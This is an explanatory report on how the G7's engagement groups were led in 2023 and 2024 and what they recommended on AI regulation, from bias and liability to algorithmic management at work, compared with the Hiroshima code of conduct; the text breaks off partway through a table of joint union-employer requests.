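# What the G7's engagement groups recommended on AI, and who led them, 2023–2025

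## What the engagement groups are and how they write their recommendations

The Group of Seven (G7) is an informal political forum of seven advanced economies: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union also takes part but does not hold the presidency. The leaders meet at a summit once a year, and their personal representatives, called sherpas, prepare it and follow up on it. The G7 has no founding treaty or permanent secretariat. The presidency rotates each calendar year. Japan held it in 2023, Italy in 2024 and Canada in 2025. According to Canada's foreign ministry, Global Affairs Canada, the presidency sets the year's priorities, hosts the leaders' summit and organises ministers' meetings.

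An engagement group is a body outside government that speaks for one part of society and sends recommendations to the G7, usually every year. The Canadian government lists seven. One of them, Science7, belongs to the science academies. The other six are:

- Business7 (B7), for the main business federations of the G7 countries and the EU
- Civil7 (C7), for civil society, mostly non-governmental organisations, including many from outside the G7
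- Labour7 (L7), for trade unions
- Think7 (T7), for think tanks and the researchers who work with them
- Women7 (W7), for feminist and women's rights organisations
- Youth7 (Y7), for young people, who take part through national delegations

The list of engagement groups is not fixed. A Pride7 and an Urban7 were also active in 2023, and Cooperation Canada, a national association of development organisations, counted a Municipal 7 among the groups when it planned its work for 2025.

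No government has to adopt the groups' recommendations, or even reply to them. On its website, C7 gives its aim as recommendations "that will be included into the G7 summit decisions", but it has no means of enforcing this. Once the leaders have published their communiqué, a group can only comment. W7 (2023) did so on 7 June 2023, about two weeks after the Hiroshima summit, in a response that welcomed the leaders' section on gender and picked out the commitments it liked. Official standing does give a group access to ministers, sherpas and sometimes the host country's leader in the months when governments are still drafting.

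### Who leads a group

Each group runs its own affairs, so there is no common rule for choosing a leader. In practice the leadership moves with the G7 presidency, and a national organisation in the host country usually takes charge. In 2023 Keidanren, the Japan Business Federation, led the B7, and its chairman chaired the group's Tokyo summit. A Japanese coalition of civil society organisations coordinated the C7, alongside an international steering committee of 17. The W7 had co-chairs, and its main secretariat was JOICFP, a Japanese organisation that works on reproductive health. When the C7 met in Tokyo that April, a representative of Italian civil society, which was to chair the group next, gave the closing address. Cooperation Canada planned to lead the C7 in 2025.

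The T7 fits the pattern less well. The Asian Development Bank Institute, the Tokyo-based research arm of a multilateral bank, hosted it in 2023. The Global Solutions Initiative, a Berlin organisation that collects the think tanks' papers, lists the institute's dean as lead chair. A chair can therefore be the head of a large federation, one of several co-chairs or the director of a research institute, and some groups have only coordinators.

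Because the groups' hosts change every year, each new host has to build its own contacts with the new presidency. It takes over last year's demands, but not necessarily the people who argued for them. In its communiqué, Think7 (2023) complained of "institutional memory loss" in the G7 and the G20, the larger forum that includes the big emerging economies. It was referring to governments' pledges, which neither the public nor governments can easily track from one presidency to the next. Think7 proposed a public dashboard of these commitments. It also kept the system of task forces that its German predecessors had set up in 2022, which is one way for a group to limit the same problem in its own work.

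The unions' group, the L7, has the most durable arrangement. The Trade Union Advisory Committee to the OECD (TUAC) represents trade unions at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a body of mostly rich countries that does much of the G7's background research. According to its *G7 and G20*, TUAC coordinates both the L7 and the unions' group at the G20 with the International Trade Union Confederation (ITUC). The host country's unions join them as partners for the year, as the Japanese confederation Rengo did in 2023. TUAC official Veronica Nilsson presented the L7's demands under both the Japanese and Italian presidencies.

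The B7 also has some continuity through its members. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which signed the B7 text in Tokyo in 2023, sent a delegation led by its president to the B7 summit in Ottawa in May 2025.

### How the groups wrote their texts in 2023

Most groups publish one main text a year and call it a communiqué, as the leaders do with theirs. The six groups worked in quite different ways in 2023, which affects how much a reader can learn from a given sentence in their texts.

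Eight federations, one from each G7 country plus BusinessEurope for the EU, signed Keidanren's *B7 Tokyo Summit Joint Recommendation* (2023). The text has five chapters, on economy and finance, trade and investment, green transformation, digital transformation and global health. It is dated 20 April, the second day of the B7 summit. That day's programme, printed in Keidanren's journal, had three debates under headings quite different from the chapter titles and ended with the delivery of the text to the prime minister. The federations must therefore have settled most of the wording before the summit began.

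The C7 worked from the bottom up and on a much larger scale. C7's *Design and Implement Sustainable Policies for Peace, Prosperity, and Transparency* (2023) gives the joint position of over 700 civil society representatives from 72 countries. They divided into six working groups, on nuclear disarmament, global health, climate and the environment, economic justice, humanitarian aid in conflicts, and the openness and resilience of societies. Coordinators from Japanese and international organisations led the groups. For example, one campaigner from the Japanese organisation Peace Boat and one from the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons led the disarmament group. Each group supplied a chapter. A subject like AI gets into such a text only if a working group takes it up, and the people who know most about it will mostly be in that group.

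Feminist experts from 38 countries drafted the W7's recommendations, and the group then held youth and public consultations on them. Registration for the public round opened on 1 March. The final communiqué was published by 7 April, nine days before the W7 summit, so the summit served to present the text and could hardly have changed it. W7 (2023) arranged its demands under five themes, from women's leadership to the financing of gender equality.

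The T7 began with an open competition. In a call that the African Centre for Cities circulated, the organisers invited experts anywhere in the world to submit abstracts of up to 300 words. The task forces' co-chairs were to choose 16 and work with the authors to turn them into policy briefs. Four task forces, including one on science and digitalisation, were to produce these briefs and four issue papers. The communiqué draws on these papers, so a single sentence in it may be based on a whole paper, unlike a bullet point in most of the other texts.

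Youth delegates negotiated their recommendations much as diplomats would. *Y7 Japan 2023* (2023), a report by Young Diplomats of Canada, the organisation behind the Canadian delegation, describes the process. More than 35 delegates from the seven countries and the EU took part. Each delegation was meant to have one negotiator in each of five tracks, but Canada sent four people, one of whom covered both climate and security. The delegates exchanged proposals online for two months and then met in Japan in April. In the digital track there was "a significant disagreement" over whether to name particular technologies, including ChatGPT and blockchain. The delegates settled it by rewording some phrases and making others more general. Neither name appears in the final communiqué (Y7, 2023), which mentions "generative AI" once, as an example of research that moves from universities into industry.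 The delegations accepted the whole communiqué unanimously.

The L7 started earliest, addressing a statement to the leaders in January 2023, the first month of Japan's presidency. Unions from all seven countries then met in Tokyo on 6 and 7 April, ahead of the G7 labour ministers' meeting. TUAC and Rengo organised the gathering in cooperation with the ITUC and the Japanese government, according to TUAC's *Labour 7 urges the G7 to support wage increases* (2023).

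Headcount is a poor way to rank the texts because the figures count different things. The C7's 700 are people who took part in working groups, and the figure is little guide to how many of them cared about any one paragraph. Eight signatures is a much smaller number, but each belongs to a federation with a formal membership and a standing claim to speak for it. The W7's 38 is a count of countries, with no figure for the experts.

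### Delivery to the host government

The groups try to finish before the summit, while the sherpas can still use what they send. The leaders met in Hiroshima from 19 to 21 May 2023, and most of the deliveries fell in a space of about two weeks in April:

- 6–7 April: the L7 unions put their proposals to Prime Minister Fumio Kishida in person during their Tokyo meeting.
- 12 April: the C7 launched its communiqué, which also went to Kishida, as the British development network Bond reported in *C7 launches sustainable policy recommendations for peace, prosperity and transparency* (2023). A state minister for foreign affairs formally accepted it at the C7 summit the next day.
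- 13 April: Kishida received the Y7 delegates, who presented their text to him.
- 17 April: W7 representatives from Italy, Uganda, Nepal, the United States and Mali handed over theirs.
- 20 April: representatives of the B7 federations brought Kishida their joint recommendation.

The T7 finished later. Its communiqué is dated April and cites a *Lancet* article of 22 April, so it cannot have been ready before the last days of the month. This left less time to influence anybody, but it let the think tanks respond to what G7 ministers had already agreed. They quoted the climate and energy ministers' communiqué of 16 April several times.

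Kishida's replies were polite but committed the government to very little. *Handing Over of the B7 Tokyo Summit Joint Recommendations* (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, 2023) records only that he gave thanks for the B7 text and wished to use it for Hiroshima. *W7 representatives handed SRHR Communique to Prime Minister Kishida* (JOICFP, 2023) reports a slightly stronger reply to the W7, in which he promised to try to bring the communiqué's "gender perspective" into the G7 discussions, though this did not commit him to any particular demand.

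The ceremony with the prime minister probably matters less than the quieter meetings with officials. The C7 summit included a session with Japan's deputy sherpa, where all six working groups could raise their points. Back home, the Canadian youth delegates argued for the Y7 text with Canada's own sherpa before the leaders met. Any national delegation or member federation can lobby its own government this way, so the recommendations can reach governments other than the host's. Under the Canadian presidency, Canada's sherpa met the civil society engagement groups on 4 February 2025, more than four months before the Kananaskis summit, according to the G7 Research Group, a University of Toronto team that follows the summits.

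A group may write separately for ministers as well as for the leaders, because ministers for labour, digital affairs or gender equality hold their own G7 meetings. Under Italy, the L7 issued a statement to the leaders in February 2024 and announced a second one on labour and employment policy. The second statement was to have its own summit in September, on the eve of the labour ministers' meeting in Cagliari.

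### Joint statements

Groups also send joint statements to the G7, which are useful evidence of what two constituencies can both accept. The unions signed two on consecutive days in April 2023.

On 21 April C7 (2023) and the L7 appealed to the leaders for higher pay, universal social protection and a binding international standard that would make companies check their supply chains for human rights abuses. On 22 April the L7 joined the employers in a statement to the G7 labour ministers. It covered skills, safety at work, minimum wages and collective bargaining, but did not include the binding standard. Neither statement mentions AI.

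Keidanren's *B7/L7 Joint Statement and B7 Employment Recommendations* (2023) contains both the second statement and a separate list of recommendations from the employers, which the unions did not sign. In that list, the employers warned against "rigid labour market regulations" and asked for more room for part-time, agency and self-employed work. Readers can compare the two parts to see where business and labour disagreed.

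The engagement groups also formed larger coalitions. After the Hiroshima summit, the C7, Pride7, T7, W7 and Y7 issued a joint text on gender equality ahead of the gender ministers' meeting. It included a short request for AI regulation based on human rights. The business and labour groups did not sign it.

### How to read a communiqué

AI is one subject among dozens in these documents. The B7's 2023 text covers it in a few paragraphs near the end of the fourth chapter, after data flows, government access to data and cybersecurity. The W7 gave it one numbered item and the Y7 one bullet point. A reader who sees only the AI passages will overestimate how much the subject mattered to the groups.

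The verb is the first indication of how strong a recommendation is. The W7 opened its recommendations on AI with "regulate", a request for law, while the B7 typically wrote "should ensure", which can be satisfied with much less. The T7's verbs ranged from "urges" and "calls on" down to "encourages" and "invites". Even a strong verb can introduce a weak request. The T7 quoted the UN secretary-general's demand to prohibit autonomous weapons and then urged the G7 "to reflect on" it. Changes of tone within a single text can also be informative. The Y7 "asked" for digital rights, but on climate it called on the G7 "in the strongest terms".

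Strong verbs can mislead, though, because they are easy for a group to use. Dates and amounts are harder to agree on in a negotiation, and outsiders can check them later. The W7 wanted at least 20% of development aid to go to programmes with gender equality as their main aim, but its item on AI has no figure or deadline and names no institution to do the work. The Y7 set a 2025 date for its charter of digital rights.

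Recommendations also differ in who is supposed to act. A request to "the G7" means a common decision that all seven governments have to accept, while a request to "each G7 member" leaves the matter to national law and allows each country to respond differently. The B7 used both forms in its digital chapter. It wanted the G7 to set up an international framework for public-private partnership on AI and other new technologies, but it asked each member to respond to disinformation "in its own way" and share what it had learned "as necessary".

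## Japan, 2023: the first recommendations after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, a month before Japan took over the G7 presidency. The engagement groups had at most five months to decide what to ask of governments on generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request.

| Group | Leader | Host organisation | Main text |
|---|---|---|---|
| B7 | Masakazu Tokura, chair | Keidanren | *B7 Tokyo Summit Joint Recommendation*, 20 April 2023 |
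| C7 | No single chair; Mariko Kinai and Hiroki Matsubara co-chaired the host coalition | Japan Civil Society Coalition on G7 Summit 2023 | *Design and Implement Sustainable Policies for Peace, Prosperity, and Transparency*, 12 April 2023 |
| L7 | No single chair; Tomoko Yoshino headed the host confederation | Rengo, with TUAC and the ITUC | Statement to the G7 leaders, January 2023 |
| T7 | Tetsushi Sonobe, lead chair | Asian Development Bank Institute | *Think7 Japan Communiqué*, April 2023 |
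| W7 | Fumie Saito, co-chair | JOICFP (main secretariat) | *W7 Japan 2023 Communiqué*, online by 7 April 2023 |
| Y7 | Wakana Asano, deputy head of the organising committee | G7/G20 Youth Japan | *Y7 Summit 2023 Japan Communiqué*, handed over 13 April 2023 |

Tokura, the chairman of Keidanren, and Yoshino attended a meeting with Prime Minister Kishida about wage rises on 15 March, according to JILAF (2023), a Japanese foundation for international trade union work. Sonobe and Kinai appeared together at a press conference for foreign correspondents (FCCJ, *Japan and the G7 process*, 2023). Matsubara's post is listed on C7's *Steering Committee* page, and Asano's is in an attendance list from Japan's Cabinet Secretariat, *出席者一覧*. Other people often spoke for the groups. The speakers at one session of the C7 summit included Ryo Saito of Rengo for the L7, Miki Nagashima of Plan International Japan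 for the W7 and Yuki Tokunaga for the Y7 (C7, *Strengthen Collaboration Among Engagement Groups*, 2023).

### Promoting AI

The business federations were the most optimistic of the six groups. Keidanren and its partners expected AI to help with climate change and supply chain disruption, and they looked forward to autonomous vehicles and personalised healthcare. They named no specific harm from AI. They were more cautious about the metaverse (shared virtual worlds) and wanted continued discussion of which of its effects on people were ethically acceptable.

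The federations proposed a public-private framework to develop AI and other new technologies and to agree common principles for them. They wanted "strong industry involvement", which they thought would encourage ethical and responsible development. Companies would therefore help write the principles that applied to them, but the federations gave unions and civil society no part in the framework.

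Their other request was for national AI policies that put interoperability first, a lesson they drew from data protection. Companies that move personal data between G7 countries rely on several separate arrangements. The federations listed an EU decision that accepts Japan's privacy rules, a digital trade agreement between Japan and the United States, a trans-Pacific trade pact, and two more still under negotiation. They hoped that governments could avoid the same fragmentation with AI by making their rules compatible from the start. The B7 did not say whether those rules should be strict or lax. But it wanted governments to build on existing national policies, and in April 2023 no G7 country had a comprehensive AI law in force.

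Think7, the think tanks' group, also recommended uses for AI, mostly to help people whom the market serves badly. It wanted the G7 to use AI for social and economic inclusion and for public services. It proposed investment in affordable AI advice for small farmers and supported using AI in education "where necessary and appropriate". It also warned that AI's rapid development was widening inequality within and between countries. To address this, it called for regulation that would give citizens digital access and control over their personal data.

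The youth delegates' positions on research and start-ups were close to those of business. Y7 asked for public-private partnerships to move frontier research in computing from universities into industry. It also wanted faster company registration and simpler rules for small firms that use non-personal data. But it expected much more than business did from the resulting companies.

### Bias, rights and liability

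W7 and C7 made almost the same demand. W7 called on the leaders to regulate AI "to ensure transparency, traceability, and accuracy to safeguard against the destructive reinforcement of" bias, and the C7 communiqué contains the same thirteen words. The W7 text was online at least five days earlier, so C7 may have borrowed the wording, but the groups could also have exchanged drafts.

"Reinforcement" describes a loop. A hiring system trained on a company's past decisions will learn the preferences of the managers who made them. If the company then uses the system to choose staff, the next set of training data will show the same pattern, perhaps more strongly. Accuracy alone does not break the loop, because a system can accurately predict whom a biased manager would have hired.

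The two sentences differ slightly, but the differences change what a law based on them would cover. The W7 wrote of "conscious and unconscious bias" in AI algorithms generally. It wanted to prevent harm to women and other marginalised communities in the labour market and wherever political, social or economic life depends on AI. The C7 left out this aim and limited its sentence to bias in "generative AI algorithms". On a strict reading, this would exclude many of the systems that sort job applications or recognise faces, because they don't generate content.

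The C7 dealt with those systems in other ways. Most of its AI text came from the working group on open and resilient societies, which Hirotaka Koike of Greenpeace Japan and Narayan Adhikari of the Accountability Lab coordinated. Their main concern was the freedom of activists and civil society organisations, and the recommendations follow from it:

- Governments should develop human rights impact assessments for use before anyone develops, deploys or uses AI, "including for national security purposes".
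- States should impose "actual liabilities" on the private entities that develop and distribute AI and spyware.
- Governments should stop the use, export, sale and transfer of surveillance technology, including facial recognition, until the authorities and companies responsible can show that it respects human rights and does not discriminate.

These are the most demanding AI proposals of 2023. The national security clause matters because governments often exempt the military and intelligence services from technology rules, and those services are among the most likely to watch protesters. The moratorium would reverse the usual burden of proof by requiring a company to show that its product does no harm, instead of letting the company sell it until somebody shows that it does. The C7 did not explain who would judge the evidence. It also did not say whether a developer would be liable for any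 harm or only for harm caused by carelessness, which is usually the main point of dispute in a liability law.

Y7 gave more detail on how its proposals would work. Its Universal Charter of Digital Rights was to cover privacy, the erasure of personal data and fairness in AI applications that deal with citizens, with obligations that depended on the "level of risk to humanity". Public registers would contain a factsheet for each product, from which people could learn when an automated system was in use, how it reached decisions and how to appeal against them or have them reversed. Independent auditors would certify the systems. The delegates also wanted young people to help define the guardrails through deliberative democracy. They did not name a body to draft the charter or say whether it would bind anyone, which made the 2025 deadline less firm.

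### Work and weapons

The unions, who had the most obvious interest in AI at work, seem not to have addressed it. TUAC's *Labour 7 urges G7 Leaders to uphold workers’ rights*, which presents the January statement, covers the cost of living, collective bargaining and the transition to a zero-carbon economy, but not AI. AI is also absent from the priorities TUAC reported from the April meeting in Tokyo and from the passages of the unions' document for Kishida that appear in TUAC's *G7 Summit*.

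Timing probably explains much of this. The unions wrote first, within weeks of ChatGPT's release and during a sharp fall in real wages. On AI, the unions and employers' joint statement of April, in the version Keidanren published, went no further than mentioning job disruption from the "green and digital transitions". A year later, under Italy's G7 presidency, the same two groups agreed a statement on AI.

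Other groups raised the subject instead in 2023. The W7 mentioned the labour market in its item on AI. In its chapter on economic justice, the C7 asked for a halt to transfers of surveillance technology aimed at workers as well as users. That request appears in JANIC's *2023年G7広島サミット C7政策提言書・G7首脳コミュニケ比較表* (2024), a Japanese-language table comparing the C7's demands with the leaders' communiqué. JANIC, a network of Japanese development organisations, had been part of the C7's secretariat.

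Think7, the think tanks' group, was the only engagement group that addressed autonomous weapons. It acknowledged that a strike without human involvement could be quick and precise, but feared "serious damage to humankind". Even so, it asked the G7 only to reflect on the ban that UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted.

The groups recommended very little on AI safety in the wider sense. Their AI passages contain nothing about people losing control of an advanced system, although the subject was already public. In March 2023 thousands of people, including prominent researchers, had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The Y7's recommendation of independent audits comes closest to a safety measure, since auditors could test for dangerous failures as well as unfairness.

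### The dispute over source code

Companies usually treat source code, the text programmers write to tell a computer what to do, as a trade secret. They worry that a government that demands it might leak it or pass it to a domestic competitor. Keidanren and its partners in the B7 asked twice for trade rules that would prohibit "requirements for disclosure of source code and algorithms". They wanted the ban in the e-commerce agreement under negotiation at the World Trade Organization (WTO), and they wanted every member of a proposed "Free and Fair Trade and Investment Club", with the G7 and the EU at its core, to accept it. Neither request includes an exception for regulators or courts.

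"Algorithms" is the more difficult word. An algorithm is a procedure for reaching a result, and the Y7 wanted the public to know how automated systems make decisions. If a government told banks to publish the factors in their loan decisions and the weight of each, a bank could object that this was its algorithm. Modern AI adds a further problem, because a large model's behaviour depends mostly on numerical parameters set during training. The B7 did not list these parameters, or the training data, among the things to protect. A regulator might therefore get access to the most informative parts of a system while the code stayed secret, unless a trade tribunal decided that the parameters were part of the algorithm.

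How much the B7's ban would obstruct the other groups depends on what those groups needed a regulator to see. The W7 did not specify this, but traceability generally means being able to follow a result back through the versions, data and human choices that led to it. Good records are enough for that, and an inspector can read them without seeing the code. The Y7's factsheets are even easier to reconcile with the ban, if "how decisions are made" means an explanation in plain language.

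The C7's demands are harder to reconcile with the ban. An impact assessment need not contain any code, since it describes a system's purpose, the people it affects and the likely harm. But to establish liability, a person wrongly identified by a face recognition system may have to prove in court that the system was defective, and the court may need to order the developer to let it be inspected. An absolute ban would prevent such an order. The moratorium raises a similar difficulty, because a company could sell its product only after producing evidence about how it works.

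Audits could satisfy both sides in many cases. An auditor can send a recruitment system pairs of applications that are identical except for the applicant's sex and compare the scores. This reveals discrimination without disclosing any code, and the auditor can publish the result. But such tests find only the faults an auditor thinks to test for and do little to explain them, and a developer who can predict the test can prepare the system for it. For high-risk uses, an auditor would sometimes need to inspect the system's internal workings, under a duty of confidentiality. The B7's wording would seem to forbid a law that made such inspections compulsory.

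The digital trade agreement between Japan and the United States already offered a workable compromise. It bars governments from demanding source code as a condition of sale, but lets a regulator or court obtain the code for a specific investigation, with safeguards against leaks. The B7 cited this agreement as one of the foundations of its own proposal, but for the rules on data flows rather than source code. If the B7's ban included the same exception for investigations, it could coexist with registers, audits and most liability claims. Governments still could not routinely inspect code before a product goes on sale, so the C7's moratorium would have to rely on outside testing.

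Two disagreements would remain. The Y7 wanted verified academic, civil and government institutions to have access to company data for public-interest research, while the B7 wanted companies to be paid for access to their data, a difference that money could settle. The disagreement over the C7's assessments of national security systems would be harder to settle, because governments keep most of that information secret and a concession from business would change little.

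The B7 lost its most important ally on the question in October 2023, when the United States withdrew its support for rules on source code and data flows in the WTO talks. The United States wanted to leave room for its own debate about regulating technology companies.

### The leaders' response

The G7's digital ministers acted first, adopting their *Ministerial Declaration* (2023) on 30 April. In it they told technology companies to behave responsibly and recommitted themselves to the UN's principles on business and human rights. The official list in *Documents and Materials*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, includes an annex on interoperability between tools for trustworthy AI. The annex was close to what the B7 had requested ten days earlier, but officials had probably been working on it for some time, since ten days is too short for the B7's text to have produced it.

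At Hiroshima in May, the G7 (2023) leaders promised to "advance international discussions on inclusive artificial intelligence (AI) governance and interoperability". They also instructed ministers to create the Hiroshima AI Process, a working group that would discuss generative AI by the end of the year. The group would cooperate with the OECD and the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an intergovernmental body. JANIC reproduces the passage, which suggests five topics: governance, intellectual property including copyright, transparency, foreign information manipulation including disinformation, and responsible use. The list does not include bias or workers. In the same week, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went further than the business federations had. He told a US Senate panel that government intervention would be "critical" to reduce the risks of increasingly powerful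 models, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported.

G7 leaders announced the outcome on 30 October (G7, 2023). They welcomed guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI systems, meaning the most capable foundation models and generative AI. Both documents have the same eleven points, with more detail in the code. Developers should test their systems for risks before and after release, publish reports on what the systems can and cannot do, share information about incidents, protect their models against theft and help users recognise AI-generated content. The code is voluntary, and each government may apply it in its own way.

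| Request of spring 2023 | Group | Counterpart in the principles and code |
|---|---|---|
| Interoperability and international standards | B7 | Developers should support international technical standards |
| AI for social and global problems | B7, T7 | Priority for AI that helps with climate, health and education |
| Transparency, traceability and less bias | W7, C7 | Public reports, technical records and measures against harmful bias, all voluntary |
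| Independent audits | Y7 | Independent outside testing, without certification |
| Human rights impact assessments | C7 | Reports should cover risks to human rights; no assessment required by law |
| Public registers and routes of appeal | Y7 | None |
| Liability for developers | C7 | None |
| Moratorium on surveillance technology | C7 | None |
| Reflection on a ban on autonomous weapons | T7 | None |
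| Ban on compelled disclosure of source code | B7 | None |

The code uses much of the W7's and C7's vocabulary, but both groups had called for regulation, and the leaders left developers to decide whether to follow the code. In form, it is closest to the common principles that the B7 wanted industry and governments to develop together. In substance, it is stricter than anything in the B7's AI passage, because it calls for outside testing and covers chemical, biological and nuclear risks, which no group had raised in connection with AI.

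JANIC's table shows that the May text matched the civil society requests only loosely. The C7 had asked for a participatory mechanism, global or regional, to monitor the development and use of digital technology, and the closest passage JANIC found was about the free flow of data across borders. The C7 had also asked for a halt to transfers of surveillance technology. For that request, the table lists a promise to help other countries expand digital access with respect for human rights.

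The unions responded fairly warmly to the summit. In TUAC's *G7 Hiroshima Summit strong words that must be followed by action*, Veronica Nilsson welcomed the leaders' recognition of collective bargaining but wanted concrete measures to follow. Civil society was less positive. The C7 had called for a summit with an "AAA" rating, for ambition, action and accountability, and judged the actual one "rainy". This verdict covered the whole summit, and AI was a minor part of it. The C7 had put nuclear disarmament first in its communiqué, and JANIC found that the leaders' text did not mention five of the eight requests on the subject, including the one for negotiations to abolish nuclear weapons by 2045.

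## Italy, 2024: AI at work and a joint text by unions and employers

Closer cooperation on AI was among the Italian presidency's top priorities, according to *The G7 and AI Governance* (Maremonti, 2024). Italy also put AI on the labour ministers' agenda, along with skills, ageing and care work. This gave the unions, which had barely mentioned AI in their 2023 statements, a ministerial meeting on the subject that they could try to influence.

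| Group | Leadership | Main text |
|---|---|---|
| B7 | Emma Marcegaglia, chair; Confindustria, host | Communiqué, 17 May 2024 |
| C7 | GCAP Italy, coordinator, with an international steering committee | Communiqué, May 2024 |
| L7 | TUAC and the ITUC, under general secretaries Veronica Nilsson and Luc Triangle | Statement to the G7, February 2024; statement to the labour ministers, before June 2024 |
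| T7 | A lead co-chair for each of four task forces; Francesco Profumo for science and digitalisation | Communiqué, May 2024 |
| W7 | Claudia Segre, Martina Rogato and Annamaria Tartaglia, co-chairs | Communiqué, May 2024 |
| Y7 | Alberta Pelino, chair; Young Ambassadors Society, host | Statement negotiated at the Y7 summit |

Confindustria is Italy's main business federation, and GCAP Italy is the national branch of the Global Call to Action against Poverty. The W7 names come from a booklet of position papers by Pontecorvo, Azzollini and colleagues (2024). The Italian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *G7 Youth Engagement Group* (2025) describes the Young Ambassadors Society as a founding member of the Y7.

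### What the other five groups asked for

AI takes up the first of five policy chapters in the B7's *Leading the transitions together* (2024), after a few paragraphs the year before. The federations gave every recommendation an "owner", which makes it unusually easy to see who was supposed to act:

- Partnerships with companies to test new uses of AI, with public incentives for start-ups and small firms (G7; money)
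- A larger AI Policy Observatory at the OECD, to compare national rules and discuss a possible transparency scheme (OECD, G7 and B7; study)
- Combining AI with other technologies, such as cloud computing and blockchain (B7 and G7; no instrument named)
- Public information on AI's benefits, spread by the media and large technology companies (G7; information)
- Degree courses, teacher training and "micro-credentials", which are short certificates in AI skills (G7 and B7; education)
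- Common definitions and approaches to regulation, developed through the OECD and the UN, as a guide for national laws (G7; law)
- A joint plan to assess AI's effect on manufacturing and technology jobs, with training advice that companies could adopt voluntarily (G7 and B7; study and voluntary rules)

The B7 also set targets for 2029. Venture capital investment in AI across the G7 was to grow by 15% from $65.5 billion, and the per capita gap between the United States and the other members was to halve. The B7 set no target for safety or for workers who lose their jobs. This time the federations named a danger, the misuse of AI by autocratic regimes, criminals and terrorists. They supported the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, which 28 countries and the EU had signed in November 2023. They mentioned bias and human rights in their request for common rules, but not the monitoring of workers.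 They also dropped the previous year's demand for a ban on compelled disclosure of source code.

The think tanks mostly recommended voluntary rules, funding and study. T7 Italy (2024) asked the G7 to create "effective instruments" for monitoring the Hiroshima code of conduct and to persuade more developers to follow it. It wanted risk-based technical standards and procedures for checking that systems meet them. Its most expensive idea was a "CERN for AI" that would give public-interest researchers computing power. CERN is the European physics laboratory whose member states share the cost of equipment that none would buy alone. T7 also called for AI literacy and retraining, exchanges between cybersecurity agencies, and an independent expert group on AI in healthcare.

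T7 was bolder than the unions on jobs, suggesting that governments explore a universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody, to support workers displaced by AI, and test ways to pay for it. It did not address employers' use of AI to manage staff. T7 also proposed a new task force to study the ethical and social effects of military AI, a firmer request than the 2023 call to "reflect" on a ban, though it still did not call for one.

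The W7 asked for much more law, and went far beyond its single item of 2023. Women7's *Feminist Demands for Building an Equal, Just, Sustainable and Peaceful Future* (2024) has AI proposals in several chapters, all addressed to the G7 leaders:

- A specialised national office to seek reports from AI developers on their training data, and to promote ways of tracing a decision back to the data behind it
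- Rules for auditing algorithmic impact assessments, before release and throughout a product's life, with certification
- A way for users to report biased systems anonymously
- Money for unbiased hiring software, tax incentives for companies to train women in AI, and credit-scoring algorithms that do not discriminate
- A new criminal offence covering technology-enabled violence, laws against sexual deepfakes, and a duty on technology companies to design for safety
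- A binding international instrument that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict others

W7's regulatory programme is the most complete that any group produced in 2024, though parts are vague. The national office "requests" things of companies, and W7 did not say whether the office could compel them. W7 gave unions no role in the arrangements, but it was concerned about employment because women hold a large share of the administrative jobs that AI may replace.

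Civil society gave AI less attention in 2024, when the working group behind most of its 2023 demands on AI no longer existed. Civil 7 (2024) had seven working groups, on the economy, climate, health, humanitarian aid, peace, migration and food, and therefore no chapter on AI. The preamble mentions using AI responsibly. The economic chapter has two more concrete requests, a global ban on automated algorithmic trading and freedom for governments to strengthen "algorithmic accountability in trade". One member, Cooperation Canada, went further on its own and called for urgent multilateral rules on AI and a seat for civil society in making them.

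Young European Leadership's *Youth 7 2024* lists tracks for Y7 delegates on digital transformation and on skills and the future of work. Adnkronos' *Italian G7 presidency banking on youth* (2024) reports that the summit's themes included AI's impact on the world.

### The unions' demands

Labour 7 (L7) made no request on AI in its general statement, which concentrated on wages, public spending and the climate. Its second statement, the *L7 Statement to the G7 Labour and Employment Track*, opens its thematic part with AI.

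It states that about 60% of jobs in advanced economies are "exposed in some way" to AI. The unions credited this figure only to "recent analysis", but it matches an estimate that the International Monetary Fund published in January 2024. The fund's economists compared the abilities each occupation needs with what AI can do. They counted an occupation as exposed if the overlap was large, whether AI would replace workers or help them.

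The economists then asked how far AI was likely to complement workers. A judge and a telephone salesperson are both exposed because they work with language. But a judge's mistakes are serious, and society wants a person to answer for them, so AI is more likely to assist judges than replace them. The fund estimated that roughly half of the exposed jobs in advanced economies could benefit from AI. For the rest, AI might reduce demand for labour, which could lower pay, slow hiring and, in some cases, eliminate jobs. The 60% figure therefore includes jobs that could benefit from AI, and the L7 did not present it as a forecast of unemployment.

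Most of the unions' AI section concerns people who keep their jobs but are increasingly managed by software. In a warehouse, for example, a handheld scanner can record the seconds between items. Software compares the result with a target, ranks the workers and sends a warning to the slowest, without anyone having to decide to discipline them. If the target is based on the average, each worker who speeds up raises it for the others. The same records show who takes breaks and, with other data, who talks to whom.

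This is algorithmic management, and it connects risks that the L7 listed separately: a faster pace of work, accidents, loss of autonomy, invasion of privacy and "extreme levels of monitoring". The L7 also warned that algorithms could make discrimination more systematic, including discrimination against union members. It mentioned "documented instances" of companies using AI to obstruct union organising but named none.

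The L7 asked G7 members and their labour ministers to:

- protect their freedom to pass national AI laws
- uphold the principle of "humans in control"
- guarantee workers' rights and international labour standards wherever employers use AI
- support collective bargaining over the introduction and use of AI
- encourage a legal right for unions to information and consultation on algorithms that affect employment
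- set up bodies to assess AI's effects, with union representatives involved
- write a policy framework based on research by the OECD and the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency in which governments, employers and unions all vote

In the L7's text, "humans in control" mostly refers to whether a person makes the decisions that affect workers. The unions did not address catastrophic risks, such as advanced AI escaping its developers.

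The L7 first asked governments to protect their freedom to legislate for their own workplaces before making any concessions in negotiations. A country has less of that freedom if it has accepted trade rules on algorithms or promised to keep its AI rules compatible with its partners', which was the business groups' main theme.

### What unions and employers could both sign

In September 2024, Labour 7, which represents unions, and Business 7, which represents business federations, issued *Shaping the advancement of Artificial Intelligence through social dialogue*. It contains seven requests to G7 members.

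| Joint request | Closest request by the L7 alone | Closest request by the B7 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans in control of AI, with protection for civic space, democracy and human rights | Humans in control | Common rules that respect human rights |
| A role for unions and employers in designing, introducing and monitoring AI at work; information and training for workers | A legal right to information and consultation | None |
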